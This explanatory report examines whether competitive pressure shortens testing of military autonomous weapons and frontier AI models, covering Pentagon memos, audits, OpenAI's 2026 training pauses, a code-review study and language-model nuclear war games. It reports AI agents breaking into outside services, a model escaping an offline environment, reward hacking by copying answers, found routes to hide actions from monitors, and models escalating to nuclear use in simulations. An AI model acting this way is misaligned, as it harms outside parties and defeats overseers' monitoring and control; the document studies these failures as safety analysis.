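The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. The doctrine affects the intervention window more than testing time. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a planned shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. According to the doctrine, American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI. This makes the security dilemma over speed an official basis for planning.

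A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This statement about current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future.

A person in the loop may still have too little time to be useful. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that somebody supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She gave no measure of how often this happens.

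### Time limits on counter-drone reviews

Hegseth's memo of September 28 on defences against drones sets the most specific deadlines. It applies whether or not the defences use AI. According to a summary by the trade publication ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals so that troops can use the equipment while others complete the documents. A commander whose request goes unanswered for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office.

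Most of this shortens waiting time rather than testing time. A legal review does not find software faults, and a second safety review of the same system for the same use will probably find fewer than the first did. Interim approval is riskier because much of it depends on what an official under pressure is willing to call manageable.

The memo also requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and it requires a signed explanation for every rejection. Hegseth reissued the memo on November 5 with changes to its legal arrangements. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the new copy requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Neither account mentions an equivalent record for approvals. An official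 who approves a faulty system may therefore have nothing to answer for until it fails, while delaying even a safe one creates a signed record.

Many of these weapons already face lighter checks. A supervised system that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base fits the directive's exemption from senior review almost exactly. Ordinary tests and the services' own safety reviews provide most of the protection for these weapons, so a hurried review would matter more than for a weapon that senior officials examine twice.

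### Who will do the testing

Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's independent test office well before he issued the AI strategy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes, judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards, and can order more tests when their software changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. He said the cuts would remove redundant work.

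Halving the staff who oversee testing means those who remain have to watch fewer programmes or spend less time on each. It does not halve the testing itself, because the services run most of the tests. Meanwhile, the number of autonomous systems is likely to grow. The Army plans to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

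The Army's plan is part of an effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026, and a team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of November 30 requires the team to propose a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command ready for initial operations by October 1. The president can create a command without new legislation, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a law.

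The team is also to try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Putting operators, developers and manufacturers in direct contact could reveal faults sooner than sending reports between separate offices, so rapid testing is not necessarily poor testing. The greater concern is whether the testers would be independent. The National Law Review expects a single task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A rival proposal from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. In either arrangement, the people who decide whether a weapon is ready would belong to an organisation whose purpose is to field it.

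### What the auditors found

In a review published on October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials helping to build 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO compared the officials' answers with six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo.

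| What the officials reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the principles | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Identifying risks is part of a team's job, so the teams in the first row may be less worrying than some of the other four, which had either found no risks or not looked for any. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain why those four had identified none.

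The third row is more troubling for circuit breakers, because a breaker has nothing to act on if no one monitors the system. But ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent. The survey also covers a single period, so it can't show whether monitoring got worse after the January strategy.

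Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which are nonbinding guidance. They told the GAO that better access to expert staff would help them do more. The office that provides this help received authority for 10 posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. The GAO judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and to define the oversight office's duties more clearly, but had carried out neither by October 22. A commitment to speed did not require leaving these posts empty, so the vacancies suggest that the Pentagon puts other tasks first.

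### The case for speed

The formula for expected harm given earlier counts the damage that a faulty system does. It leaves out the damage that a working system would have prevented if it had arrived sooner. Hegseth is right that delay belongs in the calculation. Another month of testing is worthwhile only if:

harm from faults avoided > harm the system would have prevented in that month

Suppose a unit at the front loses 10 soldiers a month to drones, and a new defence would save half of them. Another month of testing would lower the chance of a friendly-fire accident that kills 20 people from 15 to 5 percent, which would save 2 lives on average. But 5 soldiers would die because of the delay, so the unit should get the defence now. At a base far from any war, where planners expect one drone attack with 10 deaths every ten years, the same delay would cause about 0.04 deaths on average, so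 the extra testing would save nearly 50 times as many lives as the delay would lose.

In the January strategy, Hegseth tells officials to judge such trade-offs as if the country were at war. In this example, that would mean applying the front-line unit's figures to the quiet base. His concern about drones has some basis even in peacetime, since Vincent reports a recent surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. But neither the strategy nor the published accounts of the counter-drone memo include a count of lives lost to late approvals. The example also leaves out accidents that start or widen a war, which could outweigh everything it includes.

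Ukraine's position is much closer to that of the front-line unit. It tests many weapons in combat, and in July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, invited foreign companies to send theirs to be tested at the front. Combat exposes a weapon to real jamming and to an enemy trying to defeat it, which a test range can only imitate.

Combat also provides far more trials. If a weapon works 300 times without a serious fault, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its fault rate is below 1 percent. After only 30 faultless trials, the tester can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10 percent. An army at war can use a weapon 300 times within weeks, while an army at peace may never do so. But this works only if someone notices the faults. If a drone's video link fails before it explodes on the wrong vehicle, its crew may record a success or nothing at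 all. Faults in combat also harm soldiers and civilians while testers are still learning about them.

### Missing figures

The American documents establish that Hegseth wants faster fielding, has cut the staff who oversee tests, and has created a board with the power to waive requirements. They don't show how often the board has used that power, or on what. They also don't give the hours spent testing comparable weapons before and after January 2026, which an investigator would need to show that competition has shortened testing. To show harm, the investigator would also need a record of faults that appeared after fielding and that the missing tests would probably have caught, and the documents don't include one.

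Some of the missing evidence may never exist. A May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general, summarised by Military Times, found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. If the military can't trace mistakes to AI systems, it will report few AI failures even if there are many.

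There is no known public audit of China's or Russia's military AI projects comparable to the GAO's, and no public record of how long either country tests autonomous weapons. In his June memorandum, Trump asserted that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, but he cited no evidence. He may be right, but a mistaken belief about a rival can also drive a race, as it did with American missiles in the 1950s.

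## Company records: testing time in AI firms and software teams

Competitive pressure is easier to measure among AI companies than among armies, because outsiders can use the products and rank them. The research group Epoch AI ranks language models by a composite performance score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the longest after GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

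These figures give a rough idea of how much a delay shortens a model's lead. If rivals' release dates are fixed, three more weeks of testing would cut a seven-week lead to four weeks. The same delay would have shortened GPT-4's year in the lead by about 6 percent.

The count is by model, so a company that replaces its own leading model may add to it even if no rival has released a new one. Some leads may also be too small for customers to notice. Frequent releases don't prove that tests got shorter, either. A company that releases a model every two months can test each one for six months if it tests three at a time, but it needs enough testers and computers for all three.

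### Testing time at OpenAI

The main public evidence that an AI company cut its testing time is a Financial Times report of April 2025. According to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this reckless and said the company should be getting more cautious.

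Asked about the report the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson referred to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI describes "scalable evaluations" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and says it wants to ensure that they measure the right things. Such tests can cover more models without a matching increase in staff. If software can do in a day what used to take a team a month, a shorter test period need not mean a weaker test. But faster testing would not answer the complaint, reported in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), that the tests had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

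The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, whom these summaries don't name. Eight people are much less likely than one to have invented or misremembered a change, but they may share a point of view, since people who test models usually want more time. The comparison may also exaggerate the change by setting one model's whole test period against the shortest period that some testers had for other models. The report is good evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence of how far it fell on average.

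Dates also appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. According to OpenAI's card for o1, outside red teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, had access to models in the series from early August to mid-September 2024, or about six weeks. That is much longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report of April 2025. However, the red teamers received successive snapshots from different stages of training, so they could have had only a few days with the version closest to release.

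Testing periods are comparable only if each company states how long testers had the final version, how many testers there were, and what they were allowed to examine. A tester who receives the finished model on Monday and reports on Friday may find its faults, but the company has little time to fix them if it plans to release the model the following Monday.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

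The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15, four days after the Financial Times report. It focuses on three areas where AI could cause severe harm, one of which is biological and chemical capabilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that mass manipulation and disinformation no longer count as a critical risk. Dropping a category can also shorten testing, because the company has less to test for before a release.

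The update also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that it would first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

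There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival already sells a dangerous capability without safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse it can go to the rival. OpenAI's restrictions then prevent little harm and may send customers to the less careful company.

The weakness is in the third condition. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1 to 5 percent, and OpenAI would raise it to 5.5 percent by relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI could fairly say that half a point is not a meaningful increase. But if five companies reason the same way and each adds half a point, together they increase the risk by half, to 7.5 percent.

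The fourth condition only loosely limits this slide. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the required standard falls whenever the least careful developer lowers its own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the first and third conditions are met. The public acknowledgement is the only condition outsiders could easily check.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. A company might regret such a pledge because, in the race models, a developer that stops alone can lose to a less careful one. But making a pause depend on rivals is also risky. In the 2013 model, the danger is greatest when hostile competitors are nearly level, which is also when a company has the strongest competitive reason not to stop.

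OpenAI may change or remove its clause. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their training in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had slowed down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier".

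OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for the results it achieves, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company gave two reasons. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software platform, in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the framework's "critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

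On September 20, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time. A model in a supposedly offline environment had exploited a configuration error and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed 11 days later, on October 1, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and has them practise on a stored copy of parts of the web.

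The two pauses add up to 25 days, or about half of a typical seven-week lead. OpenAI's releases may not have slipped by that much, because staff could work on other things during the pauses. But the company says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models do. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI adds that stricter requirements slow its releases and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

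Pausing set the company back, which is evidence against any claim that competition always overrides caution, but it doesn't show why the company paused. Having just broken into another firm's computers, the company also had to consider lawsuits, regulators and its reputation, and it might have paused for those reasons alone.

Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong outside the company:

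| What OpenAI stopped | When | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Break-ins at Hugging Face and four other services |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on August 18 | The same break-ins, and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability |
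| Training of its most advanced models | September 20 to October 1 | A model had reached an outside chatbot, in an incident that OpenAI says it contained |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back as of November 18 | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards |

The last row is the clearest case of restraint before a release. The evidence about Astra was also a reason to act in advance, since OpenAI had defined the critical level before any model reached it. But that evidence arrived along with the break-ins, so nobody can tell whether it alone would have been enough to stop training.

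OpenAI might have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI's investigation found that training may have reinforced the behaviour behind the July incident. But such signs are easier to recognise afterwards, and a company that paused every time it caught an agent cheating might pause many times without preventing a break-in.

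The 11-day pause in September gives some evidence that extra checking can find many faults that earlier repairs missed. OpenAI had already cut many of its models' links to the internet after July, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack the system. They found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services. They also found ways out of virtual machines, which isolate a program from the computer it runs on, and a way to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separated. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reports the company's statement that no route to the internet was easy to exploit while hiding from the monitors.

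OpenAI has also set a time limit for deciding whether to stop. In the system it described in August, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring software finds something worrying. If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A person still makes the decision, so this is not a circuit breaker, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. By contrast, the Pentagon's counter-drone memo requires a signed explanation from anyone who refuses a system.

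If both steps take their full 30 minutes, an agent could keep running for an hour. That is quick for a decision by three teams, but it may be far too slow to contain a program that can copy data in seconds.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the company that made them. Some of it is still credible because it was embarrassing to admit. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing the September escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it also had little to gain from inventing. Its assurances that the problems are fixed need more evidence, since customers, investors and regulators all want to hear them.

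Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, provided a partial check. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, their researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The groups said they had not verified the repairs.

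The o1 red teamers had far less access than this in 2024. They used the model through a sampling interface or an API, which is enough to send prompts and study the answers. A researcher working inside the company can also look for faults in the monitoring, as METR and Redwood did when they found some.

Companies still limit access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, says that Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may share most information with METR, but not model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from its pilot there. Readers of the published report can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or prevents embarrassment.

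Neither arrangement directly answers the question the Financial Times raised in 2025. An embedded researcher could record when each test began and ended and whether managers cut it short. This record would be more reliable than anonymous recollections and wouldn't have to reveal anything about a model's design.

Employees who talk to outsiders also take a risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it was not punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also say the dismissals will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whoever is right, staff who watched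 the firings have a reason to stay anonymous or say nothing. Anonymous accounts are harder to check, but excluding them all would leave mainly what the companies choose to publish.

### When code outruns its reviewers

Software companies keep better records of their checks than AI developers publish. When programmers want to change a shared program, they submit a "pull request", which a colleague can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the program. The system records and dates each step, so researchers can see how review has changed without relying on people's memories.

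*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within 12 months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

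To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's monthly output changed after adopting AI tools. They compared this with the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. This controls for permanent differences between developers, such as skill, and for events that affected the whole company. The main estimates cover the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

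Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the more cautious main estimate, AI accounts for an increase of about 46 percent, and the rest of the doubling may have had other causes. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more requests to read, and the requests were typically longer.

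The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took up the slack, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of how much code people stopped reading:

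| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many requests as before, but the number that went through without human review rose about ninefold. Checking per change fell because AI sped up writing code more than reviewing it, so the company did not need to order anyone to check less. The same could happen at an AI developer that releases more models each year with the same number of testers, even if nobody there wants to test less thoroughly.

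Many of the remaining reviews were also brief. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like overload than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, though that bias could explain some of it. Reviewers were no less likely to look at a request labelled as AI-written than at another request by the same author in the same month, and AI-written requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging.

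The missing reviews may have done harm even though two common measures of quality hardly moved. One was the merge rate, the share of requests that end up in the program. Reviewers help decide what to merge, so the rate can stay high because they have become less strict.

The revert rate, the share of requests that undo an earlier change, is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge. It fell slightly even though reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4 times, because all requests per developer rose 1.8 times. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and that may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

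Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written request. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but add that these measures miss defects, outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. A fault that appears after a year would fall outside most of their data.

The study has other limits as evidence about races. The pressure came from an executive's target, not directly from a competitor, and output barely changed on the date of the announcement. The study has a comparison group for its estimates of output but not for the trends in review, so it can't show that AI caused the decline in review. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, which probably made the increase in code larger than it would be elsewhere.

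Public code from many organisations shows a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for requests with such traces. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active contributors account for most of it.

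The paper calls one group of contributors "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. They were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before any of the detection methods found AI-written requests. AI probably widened an existing gap, and a project could narrow it by requiring human review for its few most prolific contributors.

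## Experiments: war games and decisions under time pressure

No known war has begun with two armies' machines provoking each other, so researchers can't study that danger through records of tests and reviews. They simulate it with war games, in which players command imaginary forces through a crisis and face the consequences of their decisions.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, drew on a war game in which players commanded autonomous systems and could choose how much those systems did on their own. In the game, the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation.

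Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. A commander in the security dilemma over speed might therefore also hand decisions to machines to show resolve to a rival. Doing so shortens the intervention window, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading the other side's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate. The study was exploratory, and one game can show that speed may cause unintended escalation but not how often it would.

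### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can use language models to simulate a crisis many times at little cost. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had models run simulated nations, and several tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne summarises both studies this way in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and adds that such experiments typically used single decisions or simplified scoring, which can't show how rivals behave as they get to know each other.

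Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, therefore had three newer models play much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

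On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a severity number but showed the models only the descriptions. Territory shifted towards the side that took the more severe action, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

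### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models knew from the start. If a game reached its deadline, the side with more territory won.

The win counts in the table exclude games in which a model played itself. On Payne's scale, 80 is a full-scale conventional assault, 175 is moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 450 is using a tactical nuclear weapon, and 1,000 is a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

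| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2's behavior changed much when games had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its four open-ended games against another model and in all eight games with a deadline. If it were equally likely to use them in both kinds of game, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Claude behaved much the same in both but lost far more often with a deadline, mainly because GPT-5.2 beat it in all three of their deadline games.

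In one of those games, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 was behind on the 15th and final turn. It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It had written that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". In another game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12 and wrote in its notes that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a sign that its resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

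A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would probably have rated GPT-5.2 the safest of the three. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent. That means more tests, and a developer in a hurry could easily skip the extra ones because the model would already have passed the others.

Payne's games, though, set deadlines in turns, not seconds. A model went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first, so the games show how it behaves when it is losing and has no further chance to recover, but not how it would behave with less time to think.

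This could still matter for circuit breakers, because an AI system that can predict when it will be halted also faces a deadline. If it is behind on its task, it may do something drastic before the halt. The risk would be greater with planning software that reasons about its remaining time than with a drone on a simple timer, though Payne tested neither.

### How much the rules explain

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the instructions warned that whichever side hesitated "faces total annihilation". In another, they said that "all options must be considered" because defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

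In the contest over minerals, the loser faced economic and technological decline rather than destruction, but GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which he did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. These results weakly suggest that the deadline itself mattered, but a proper test would run every scenario many times both with and without a deadline.

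At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls the study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it. The scoring rewarded some of the violence. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and neither side lost points for civilian deaths. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted such a threat to work had a reason to use one. The models never saw the scoring formulas in numerical form, but they saw the results of each turn and could have learned from them.

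No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unwilling to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also explain it, because concessions lose ground in the game and the models may have been playing to win.

The rules also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that Payne's software would replace it with something one to three steps more severe. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a less severe action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong,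 takes its title from this result and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents.

The objection is strong. The games averaged about 13 nuclear-level moves. At a 10 percent risk per move, about three games in four would have at least one accident, so Payne's figure of 86 percent mostly reflects the risk he chose. The models' behavior after an accident is more informative. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. That side could have explained, but models sometimes planned instead to exploit the impression that they were reckless. In a real crisis, a malfunction could also look deliberate to the other side.

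League and Dawson (2026) found less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put two AI players in charge of nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The countries avoided war over several turns, although there were nuclear demonstrations. Earlier work by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne had led League and Dawson to expect more escalation, so they raised the stakes, partly by giving one country new tactical nuclear weapons. Their first result is a reason not to treat escalation as a fixed trait of language models. How often a model escalates depends on the crisis the researchers write for it, and nobody knows which of these crises most resembles the one an army would face.

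The models' choices also had no real consequences. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested soon. Defence ministries are more interested in using AI for analysis and advice. His games are therefore better evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend to an officer than of what an army would do.

Payne's rules also had no circuit breaker, but one would be simple to add. The software could freeze both sides for two turns after the first use of a nuclear weapon and let them explain any accidents. If fewer games then ended in all-out war, that would be modest evidence for a pause. The games could also show whether a pause gives the losing side a new deadline to act before, which would be just as useful to know.

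### People who check a machine's advice

If an AI system only gives advice, its mistakes do harm when a person accepts them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, would accept such mistakes. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or completely hidden.

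After answering, a participant usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

People with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The predicted chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The differences are small, however, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

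Participants switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Time pressure may not explain the difference, because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. The time limit applied to the first answer, which participants gave before seeing any advice, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they have only seconds to check a machine's advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the others about 18 percent, after adjustments for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of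 AI.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The other group got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and cadets are not yet officers who have made such decisions in combat.

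Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. This difference is sensible if the description is accurate. But a rushed test programme can miss faults and also lead officers to trust the faulty system because it has been certified.

Too little trust can be as dangerous as too much. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, in 1988 the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the airliner down.

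### A stop button and a few seconds

An officer with a stop button has a harder job than the cadets did. The cadets formed their own view before the advice arrived, so they had something to compare it with. An officer supervising a fast weapon may see the machine's decision first and then have to work out whether to object. The officer's most likely mistake is failing to press the button in time because nothing prompted them to. The experiments measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but not how often they failed to act without a prompt.

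Suppose an officer has an intervention window of 15 seconds between the first sign of a mistaken attack and the impact. The alert takes 3 seconds and aborting the attack takes 2, which leaves 10 seconds to decide, the longer of the two time limits in the experiments. If the army buys a faster missile that halves the window to 7.5 seconds, and the alert and the abort take as long as before, the officer has 2.5 seconds to decide, a quarter of the original time.

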